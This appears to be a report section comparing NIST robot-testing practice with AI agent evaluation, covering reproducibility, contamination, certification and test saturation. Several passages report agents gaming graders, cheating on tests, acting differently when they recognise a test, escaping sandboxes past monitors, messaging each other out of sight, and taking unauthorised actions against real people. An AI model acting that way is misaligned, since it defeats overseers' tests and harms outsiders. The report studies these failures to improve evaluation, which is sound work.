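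The other weakness is that the check can make the results less independent. Under E177, results are independent only if no earlier result influenced them. A laboratory that keeps adjusting its set-up until its score matches the developer's will report agreement even if both scores are wrong. The guidance offers a partial remedy, which is to use separate items for adjustments and for the final score. Evaluators could also commit in advance to publishing the final score, whether or not it matches the developer's.

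Most existing reruns of developers' tests involve two laboratories and differ from the original test in more than one way. For example, Grok 4's two scores on SWE-bench Verified came from different scaffolds, so we can learn little about reproducibility from the gap between them. Anthropic's mismatch with the Terminal-Bench leaderboard is more informative, because the company traced it to how memory limits were enforced. Organisers of E691 studies hope to find this kind of cause when a laboratory's results are unusual, but comparing one pair of systems cannot show how much laboratories differ in general.

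A proper study need not be very expensive. If eight laboratories each ran three agents four times on a suite of 100 tasks, they would make 9,600 attempts. At about $1.84 per attempt, the average for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's repetitions, these would cost roughly $18,000, though newer models and longer tasks could cost far more. It would be harder to ensure that every laboratory tests the same agent. Laboratories could check a hash if the model's weights are public, but the provider of a hosted model would have to keep the version and the serving software fixed until the last laboratory had finished.

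## What changes when the system under test can learn, recognise or exploit the test?

NIST describes its robot tests as "not intended to surprise anybody" and wants developers and operators to practise them. A team that spends months driving over wooden ramps usually ends up with a stronger robot and a better operator, and both improvements carry over to other rough ground.

Practice can also raise a score without improving the skill. If the hazard labels in a search test always hung in the same places, an operator could name them from memory without looking through the robot's camera. Some of NIST's tests avoid this because the answer changes each time. The microphone check in Throw Distance uses random numbers, so even a practised operator needs a working microphone to hear them. The 2011 roster in NIST's guide also includes navigation and search tests in random mazes.

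Practising for a test is harmless as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the skill being tested. Ramp tests for robots meet this condition fairly well. Tests of AI agents often don't, because a model can memorise an answer, look it up during the test, or satisfy the grader without doing the task.

### Practice and contamination

Suppose the login fault described earlier came from a real public program. The fix would probably be public too, and a model trained on it could reproduce it without diagnosing the fault. This contamination can happen by accident, because model developers collect training text from websites where programmers discuss bugs and benchmarks.

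Developers also train agents by letting them attempt tasks in sandboxes and rewarding success, which is closer to practising on a robot course. An agent that repairs thousands of programs may get better at repairing programs in general. But the reward depends on the grader, so the agent can also learn other ways to earn a good grade.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that was supposed to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to copy the original into its submission and received a high reward. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the resulting model more likely to use similar methods in later tests.

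Testers can find out what an agent has learned from practice by giving it new tasks of the same kind. If it scores about as well on them, it has probably learned the skill. If it scores much worse, it may have relied on memory or on quirks of the old tasks, though testers would also need to check that the new tasks are not harder.

### Secret tests

NIST publishes building instructions for many of its robot courses, but it keeps the test data secret in a new AI programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), so that developers can't train their models on it. NIST (2026) describes AITE as a "sequestered testbed" that uses blind data to reduce the risk of contamination.

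AITE does not yet test agents. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it starts with models that interpret images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute a dataset to learn how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model to compare it with others under the same criteria. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases admits only a few outside models and tasks.

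NIST cautions that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other uses. It also warns against treating a published result as government approval of a product.

Secrecy makes a test harder to check. The audits that found broken tasks in public benchmarks depended on access to the tasks and graders. With a secret test, outsiders must rely on the organisation that runs it to find such defects. They also can't build their own copy, so nobody can measure how well independent laboratories agree. Developers also learn less from a failure they can't examine. The makers of throwable robots, for example, improved their wheels because they could see how the wheels broke.

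Each use of a secret test can also expose its questions. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. A contract can forbid this, but a breach would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Publishing part of the material restores some of the ability to check results. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, suggests releasing the records of a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. It notes that public records of SWE-bench attempts let users go back and measure the effect of a loophole once it was discovered.

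### Fresh tasks from a public specification

Testers can also publish the rules for making a task and keep only the particular tasks secret, much as NIST does with its random numbers. For the login fault, a program could generate a new website each time, with different code and field names and the fault in a different place. The grader would still try an empty password and a missing one.

A developer could use the public rules to generate practice tasks. That would be harmless if the tasks varied as much as real login faults do, but if they differed only in their field names, an agent could memorise one repair and adapt it.

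Fresh tasks make laboratories harder to compare, because one laboratory may draw easier tasks than another. The formula from Milletarì and Kundu gives a rough estimate of this effect. If two laboratories each run the same 100 tasks four times, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% as in the earlier example, their scores should differ by less than about 5.7 points 95% of the time. If each draws its own 100 tasks, that limit rises to about 9.8 points, even if the laboratories are otherwise identical.

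They can avoid this problem by sharing a seed, the starting number from which a program generates an apparently random sequence. Before the test, the organisers publish the generator and a hash of the seed. The laboratories use the same seed, so they get the same tasks, which no developer has seen. Afterwards the organisers reveal the seed, and anyone can check it against the hash, recreate the tasks and look for defects. The seed has to be too long to guess, and each round needs a new one.

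### How often do agents cheat?

Fresh tasks prevent memorisation, but an agent can still cheat during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report CAISI's findings from searching the records of its own past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition does not require intent to deceive.

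They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer. Because this happens during the test, it can affect even a task written after the model's training ended. In "grader gaming", the agent gets a good score without doing the intended task. The table shows how often each kind produced a successful result.

| Test | What agents did | Kind | Share of attempts |
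|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the program, which contained the repair | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks from the program, or wrote code that fitted only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Overloaded the target instead of using the assigned weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

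These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. According to CAISI, all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. Grader gaming therefore added about one percentage point to o4-mini's score and, as far as CAISI could tell, nothing to the other four models' scores. Both cases of reading a later version of the program came from one of those four, OpenAI's o3.

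The highest rate was on a test that CAISI had not published. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench combines public tasks with private ones, and several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. Keeping a test secret does little to prevent this kind of cheating, since an agent can discover a weak grader on its own.

Failed attempts to exploit the test were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. In other cases, models edited the tests that would check their code, but the grader restored the originals before scoring.

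Those models date from 2025 or earlier. AISI's more recent *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task. It found no clear link between capability and how often models cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. But a more capable model may succeed more often when it tries. In Cursor's tests, blocking access to published fixes lowered a newer Claude model's score far more than an older one's.

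### Rules and penalties

Under ASTM's ramp standard, the operator knows in advance what counts as a fault. CAISI found its own instructions to agents less clear. They did not forbid looking up Cybench answers. On CVE-Bench, they forbade looking up "any additional information" about the weakness, although CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. An agent that obeyed the rule would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

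The new rules allow agents to inspect the source code, but not to look for detailed analyses of the weakness. An agent also fails if it produces the required effect without using the assigned weakness. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and limits internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also suggests adding checks that the agent can't see, so that code written to fit the visible tests will fail.

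Even with a clear rule against cheating, testers must decide how to score attempts that break it, and their choice affects the result. CAISI suggests discarding these attempts if there are only a few, and automatically marking them as failures if cheating is common. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 properly, fails 30 and cheats on 10. Its score is 70% if the cheating goes unnoticed, 67% if testers discard those 10 attempts, and 60% if they count them as failures.

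Discarding the attempts in which the agent cheated can inflate its score if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because this removes the hardest tasks from the average. Counting those attempts as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks properly. To measure ability, testers could close the loophole and run the ten tasks again. If the test is meant to show whether the agent follows rules, the original attempts should count against it.

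### Four cameras and a transcript

NIST records its robot trials on video with four synchronised pictures, which together show the robot from at least two angles, the operator's screen and the operator's actions. If the robot hits a barrier, reviewers can see whether the operator steered badly or the camera picture froze.

The nearest equivalent for an agent is the transcript. Testers need it to detect cheating, because the final result may look perfect. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving its tasks. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

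The table compares the robot views with the records that an agent test could keep.

| View of the robot trial | Record of the agent test | Weakness of the agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Robot from outside, two or more angles | Network traffic and changes to files, recorded outside the sandbox | Testers may not keep these records |
| Operator's screen | Tool results and other text that the model received | Long attempts produce too much text for people to read |
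| Operator's actions | The model's commands and written reasoning | The reasoning may leave out the cause of an action |

AISI's results illustrate the last weakness. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Asking them afterwards was also unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A robot operator may also misremember a trial, but the video provides an independent record.

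NIST then reviews the data in five stages. The administrator and the operator review the form together just after the trial, and both initial it. In the second and third reviews, the test staff check that they copied the data correctly and agree on how to treat unusual events. The developer checks the electronic form next, and the test director makes a final check with the video.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a review by several language models. Each model receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant message numbers so that a person can find them. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case.

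When CAISI developed this system, it began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the reviewers miss. It also used disagreements between the reviewers to find unclear instructions. NIST's staff do something similar when they discuss unusual events as a team.

In robot tests, the operator can object to a score on the day of the test and the developer can raise problems before publication, but CAISI's procedure has neither stage. Agent testers could send the developer the flagged transcripts and publish any disagreement, but they would have to leave out any secret tasks.

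Reviewing every transcript may also be impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude models had reached real outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but it can't rule out cases of a kind that neither stage could recognise.

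### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during those tests. The tests correctly showed that the cars could run cleanly, but not that they would do so on the road.

An AI model can also notice signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or a convenient opportunity to misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

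This evaluation awareness is a limited problem for tests of ability. Recognising a test does not let an agent repair a program it could not otherwise repair, unless it remembers the answer or cheats. It might do badly on purpose, which matters in tests of dangerous abilities, but a genuine success still proves that it can do the task.

Tests of conduct are more vulnerable than tests of ability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that they must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not what it can do. Behaving well often takes no special skill, because the agent only has to leave a file alone or decline a request. A good score may therefore mean that the agent generally behaves well, or only that it does so when it suspects a test.

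Suppose an agent misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects nothing and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of attempts, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 2.7%. Repeating the test thousands more times would make this figure more precise but no closer to 20%. Other laboratories would get the same wrong answer if their copies of the test were equally easy to recognise.

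Testers could report results separately for attempts in which the model mentions a test and attempts in which it doesn't. This comparison is imperfect because more suspicious-looking scenarios may also offer more temptation. It also depends on the model writing down its suspicions, which AISI's December results make less certain. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model had managed problems longer than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

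Monitoring only an agent's actions has limits too. In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

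Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for agents is to monitor their behaviour in real use and compare it with the test results. This requires users' consent or strong privacy protection, and it can find problems only after the agent is in use.

### Tests that affected real people

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer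 refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the model's 43, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs. These rates come from an unusual set-up and are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

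AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued the task persistently, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by exceeding the scope of the task. But other agents had everything they needed for the intended solution and still broke the limits.

The agents may also have thought that their targets were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports in its October account that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower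 the rate of attacks.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make an agent's conduct look worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because an agent that wrongly decides that people are simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but they more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Either could produce this result, so repeating the test would not resolve the disagreement.

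### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal hacking tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, calls this the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test environment and hacking another company.

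The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the correct answer but continued because they had read that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

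OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate, but they left messages for one another and shared discoveries. In AISI's test, one agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This sharing is a statistical problem as well as a security problem, because the runs are no longer independent. If one agent finds an answer and 20 others copy it, the testers have only one independent success to analyse.

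OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions used in ChatGPT. A test with reduced safeguards therefore can't be used to estimate how the product will behave, and good behaviour in the product doesn't show that such a test will be safe to run.

In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had connected it to the real internet through an error in the set-up. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, months before OpenAI's, but Anthropic discovered it only in August.

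### Walls, ropes and stop buttons

Robot testers use simple physical protection. Walls keep the robot on the course, and a helper can hold a belay rope. Many robots also have an emergency stop, a button that cuts power to the motors.

A plywood wall works because the robot is not looking for a way through it, but an agent stuck on a task may look for a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found unknown weaknesses. Testers therefore need to check a sandbox against agents at least as capable as the ones they plan to test, and repeat the check for each new model. OpenAI is now investing in using its own models to test its isolation continuously.

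Nobody was watching AISI's agents the way the person holding a belay rope watches a robot throughout a test. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

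A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic in the long term.

Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. A robot without power stays where it is, but an agent may leave messages, accounts and code on other people's computers. AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what its agents had left behind.

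Task design can provide some of the protection. Both AISI and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to go out of bounds when a task seemed impossible. Testers already run a reference solution before the test to check that a task is valid, and this would also remove one reason for agents to look for an unintended route. AISI is adding checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. Some research tasks have no known solution, so agents also need an acceptable way to give up. A robot developer can abstain from a test, and OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

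AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, and can now resume most of its work. These changes make the tests safer, but they also change the apparatus. An agent with less internet access may score lower than it would have in July, and an agent that notices the monitoring may behave better. AISI could connect the old scores with the new ones by retesting some older models under the new conditions and comparing the results with their earlier scores.

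## Who decides that a result is good enough, and how long does it stay valid?

The stair test produces a number, such as 27 climbs in 15 minutes, but sets no pass mark. A bomb squad that works in apartment blocks may need a faster robot, while one that mostly inspects parked cars may not need a robot that climbs stairs. So the users of the tests decide what is good enough. Their decision becomes binding when they write it into a contract, or when an organisation uses it to certify someone.

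### How a buyer sets a threshold

Under NIST's guide, a buyer chooses 20 to 30 tests and ranks the five to ten that matter most. In its example of a light reconnaissance robot, the priorities are weight, sharpness of vision, inspecting the underside of vehicles, climbing wet 45° steel stairs, and radio range. Endurance and throwing distance are on a secondary list.

For each test, the buyer sets an objective, which is the score it would like, and a lower threshold, below which it will reject the robot. The gap between them lets developers give up some speed, for example, to reduce cost.

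NIST suggests taking these scores from its database of tested robots. Buyers can choose only values that real robots have achieved, and can see how many robots each choice would rule out. If several robots score near a useful level, the guide recommends adopting that level, as long as the buyer finds it acceptable. This keeps buyers from demanding a combination of abilities that no robot has. But a threshold chosen this way reflects what available robots can do, which may be less than the job requires. If every robot in a class completed only 60% of its attempts at some task, they would all meet a 60% threshold, even if the job needed 95%.

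NIST also lets a test's sponsor change the reliability target, usually 80% reliability with 80% confidence, to suit how well the mission could withstand a failure. Higher targets require much longer trials. At 80% confidence, a robot needs 32 successes in a row to demonstrate 95% reliability and 161 to demonstrate 99%.

The best-documented purchase is the one behind the Throw Distance test. JIEDDO, the US military office that dealt with improvised bombs, considered nine configurations of very light robots and chose 27 test methods to specify what it wanted. It first bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. In another case, 13 federal, state and local bomb squads in the Washington area chose 29 test methods to specify robots for handling suspicious packages on buses and trains.

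NIST's total of more than $60 million in specified purchases is probably about ten years old, since Jacoff and colleagues already gave it in their account of the 2015 training exercises. If the total includes the JIEDDO purchase, that one buyer accounted for roughly half of it. Saidi gives a newer figure of more than $300 million, but it covers purchasing decisions that NIST helped to inform, which is a looser connection than specifying a robot by its test scores.

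The tests do not measure price, so some buyers asked each developer what it would supply for a fixed sum. For $100,000, one developer might offer two robot bases, an arm and a fibre-optic cable, while another might offer only a basic robot with a simple control station. Buyers of AI agents could usefully ask the same question. On one web test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one agent cost nine times as much as another with similar accuracy.

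### Testing again on delivery

NIST suggests an acceptance threshold for delivered robots of 80% of the original scores. The buyer can change this threshold, for example if the buyer ordered a slightly different configuration.

A robot can meet this 80% threshold and still fail the reliability rule, whose target is also 80%. Suppose the original robot climbed the stairs 27 times in 15 minutes without a failure, and the delivered robot makes 27 attempts in the same time but fails five. Its 22 successes are 81% of the original score, so it passes the acceptance test. But five failures in 27 attempts are too many for the reliability rule, which allows three in 30. A buyer who cares about reliability should check the number of failures as well as the rate of successful climbs.

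A long list of tests also makes a false alarm likely. If a sound robot has a 5% chance of scoring below the acceptance score on any one test, and the tests are independent, it has a 75% chance of failing at least one of 27 tests (1 − 0.95²⁷). The contract therefore needs a rule for a single failure, such as a longer repeat of that test. A company that sets minimum scores for an agent on many benchmarks needs such a rule too.

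### Four kinds of certification

People use "certification" for statements about a product, an operator, a laboratory or a result. These statements need different evidence, and robot testers have made more progress with some than with others.

A product certificate usually concerns safety. For industrial robots, the main international safety standard is ISO 10218, which covers requirements such as emergency stops and the protection of people near the machine. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify robots. A manufacturer may declare that its robot complies, or pay an outside body to check. ASTM's tests measure performance, which is separate from safety. An arm that returns to the same position within 0.02 mm can still crush a hand, and meeting the safety requirements does not make an arm accurate enough for its job.

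Product certification is less settled for robots that rely on AI. Saidi lists a lack of safety standards for "physical AI" among the pressures on US manufacturers. He also reports that regulators have no independent way to evaluate, before deployment, whether the AI in automated road vehicles makes safe driving decisions. ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance, was still a working draft. Even an emergency stop is complicated for these robots, because one that loses power may fall on someone. Robot certifiers therefore have long experience with guards and stop buttons, but less to teach agent testers about decisions that a machine has learned to make.

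Operator certification is most developed for drones. In NIST's open test lane, pilots fly five set paths and point the camera at targets. The lane's spacing equals the altitude, so testers can scale it to the aircraft. The smallest version fits on an indoor basketball court. The five proficiency levels start with open lanes, move on to close inspection of obstacles, and end with dark, confined spaces without satellite navigation.

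According to Saidi, organisations including the National Fire Protection Association and the Airborne Public Safety Association have adopted the tests to certify thousands of drone pilots, and there are more than 1,000 test proctors. The fire association's standard for public-safety drones also refers to the tests in its job requirements. Each organisation sets its own threshold, so two certified pilots may have met different thresholds, and an employer needs their scores to compare them.

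NIST offers the novice, proficient and expert bands for bomb-squad operators only as an example of what a community might use for "eventual certification". It also notes that the operators' skill can fade and suggests testing them periodically.

Laboratories can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records for a stated list of tests. Accreditation shows that the laboratory can carry out those tests properly, not that any robot did well in them. NIST runs a general accreditation programme for US laboratories, but it calls the sites that host its robot tests "participating" or "collaborating" facilities, not accredited ones.

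The narrowest claim covers a single result, for example that a named configuration failed twice in 30 repetitions on a certain day. NIST's procedure comes close to certifying such a claim. The data go through the five reviews described earlier, and a green mark shows that the trial met the statistical rule. Buyers of industrial arms often have only the manufacturer's own figure, such as the position repeatability in a brochure.

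### What exists for agents

By December 2026, NIST had several projects on agents, but none of its announcements included a certification scheme. The table compares NIST's work with the four kinds of certification.

| Subject of the certificate | Counterpart for agents | NIST's closest work |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A model and its scaffold | Voluntary guidance, with no requirements to certify against |
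| Operator | The person who supervises the agent | Nothing like the drone tests |
| Laboratory | The institute or company that runs the evaluation | Draft guidance on good practice, without accreditation |
| Result | A score from an independent tester | AITE, the blind-data programme, which does not yet test agents |

NIST released the draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wants it to inform purchasing as well as research. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

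The guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, leaves a similar gap. It excludes not only agents but also the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can follow it closely and still have no basis for calling a score of 70% good enough.

In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a wider programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines and security evaluations that would inform "consumer comparison". These evaluations could give buyers something like the robot database, which lets them choose their own thresholds.

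The work on identity also matters for certification, because a certificate is of little use if nobody can confirm that the agent in use is the one that passed. This work was still at the level of design principles in October, when Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) appeared as the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until 22 February. In such evaluations, "uplift" means the extra ability people gain from using a system.

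The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

A bomb squad that sets its threshold too low when buying a robot bears much of the risk itself, but if an AI company sets too high a threshold for calling a model dangerous, the victims may be people who never bought anything from it. With industrial robots, safety standards protect bystanders, whatever the buyer and seller agree about performance. For hacking by AI models, the developer often sets the threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models' cyber abilities on a scale whose levels include "Critical". An outside institute can supply evidence for or against a rating, but that does not give it a say in where the levels are set.

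### Should anyone certify agents now?

One argument for certification is that people already treat test results as if they were certificates. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance, and that some of the people using them have no technical background. It asks NIST to address evaluation for certification. If NIST does not, insurers and regulators may still rely on scores without agreed rules for what a score has to show.

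Certification could also spread the cost of testing. A small company is unlikely to run an agent hundreds of times before buying it, just as a small police department is unlikely to build 30 robot tests. According to PYMNTS, policymakers and regulators are also putting more emphasis on independent testing before deployment, and the Hugging Face incident renewed scrutiny of how evaluators work.

The drone tests suggest that certifiers don't need to wait for a finished standard. Saidi describes organisations that certify pilots with tests that ASTM is still standardising. But unlike a pilot, a hosted agent can become a different system overnight if its provider changes the model. A certificate for the old configuration would then provide little evidence about the new one.

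The choice of measure is another obstacle. Princeton University argues in its comment to NIST that evaluations should aim to measure reliability as well as accuracy. A certificate based on average accuracy could go to an agent that fails unpredictably.

Laboratories might also disagree about which agents pass. In the invented example with four laboratories, single runs had a reproducibility standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the pass mark is 60%, an agent that averages 62% across all laboratories has about a 23% chance of failing a single run at a random laboratory. If it failed, the developer could try another laboratory. Without real precision data, a certifier can't tell how large this problem is. Certificates of good conduct would be even less reliable, because an agent may behave better when it recognises the test.

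Users could instead check each piece of an agent's work. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes a demonstration with an agent that writes research reports from a fixed set of documents. A second model compares every cited claim with its source, checking separately for unsupported claims, lost caveats (such as "suggests" becoming "proves"), and conclusions broader than the evidence. The agent's developers hope that it will eventually use this feedback to correct its own reports.

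Such checks still work after the agent changes, whereas a certificate no longer applies. They suit reports, which someone can correct before use, but come too late for an email the agent has already sent. The checking model also makes mistakes, so someone has to test it.

Most of these objections apply to certificates for products. An independent tester could already issue a dated statement that a named configuration scored 62% on a named version of a test, because the statement would not cover later versions. Accrediting laboratories is also feasible in principle, since it depends on their methods and not on any agent staying the same. However, ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can, and agent testers have made few such comparisons. Certifying that an agent is safe or reliable in general would take much better evidence than testers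 have now.

### How long does a result last?

NIST calls robot capability data "short-lived" because the technology keeps changing, and gives this as a reason to run many quick tests instead of a few long ones. An old result can still be correct. A robot that crossed a 20 cm hurdle in 2013 would presumably cross it today, if maintained. But the robot may no longer be among the best in its class, and a threshold based on its 2013 rivals may now be too low.

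A result showing that an AI agent failed a task goes out of date faster than one showing that it succeeded, because someone may build a scaffold next month that lets the same model succeed. A certificate that a model lacks a dangerous ability would therefore need an early expiry date, even if nobody changed the model.

Periodic retesting also has different purposes for people and agents. Drone pilots and robot operators are retested because they lose skill without practice. A model with fixed weights doesn't lose skill this way, but the websites, software and people it deals with change, so its old score may be accurate only for conditions that no longer exist.

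Robot standards change slowly. ASTM published editions of its ramp standard, E2826, in 2011 and 2020. Work on a practice for recording assembly task boards began in July 2023, and the practice was still a proposal in May 2026. ASTM's record of the project lists one item that needed another vote after a subcommittee ballot and a second item in a main committee ballot. Slow revision does little harm when the task stays relevant, as climbing slopes and stairs has.

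Agent tests can become too easy before a standards committee finishes its first ballot. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the small, weakly defended network that AISI uses to test models' hacking ability. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two models had beaten its hardest network by December. The progression took about eight months, less than a quarter of the time the task-board practice had spent in development.

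The hardest network simulates a company's systems. AISI had hardened it and had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

The conditions were easier than AISI intended. The developers' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the agents extra access at the start. The models still did original security research to get in, so the result is strong evidence of ability. But it does not show how often they would succeed from the intended starting point. Similarly, a robot that crosses a hurdle built 10 cm too low has not shown that it can cross one of full height. AISI could measure the agents' success rate from the intended starting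 point by correcting the error and repeating the test.

### How robot tests avoid a ceiling

A test is saturated when most systems score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. Robot testers avoid this by making the apparatus adjustable. The hurdle in NIST's training lanes is built from stacked pallets and pipes and rises in steps of 10 cm. The training stairs have wooden treads at 40°, while the standard test goes up to 45° and adds rounded steel treads and water.

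The administrator starts at a setting that the robot can probably manage and moves to harder ones until the robot reaches its limit. The main result is the hardest setting at which the robot met the reliability target. Testers can compare a robot that scores 40 cm with one that scored 20 cm ten years earlier, because both scores are on the same scale. If robots start to clear the highest hurdle, the testers can add another pallet.

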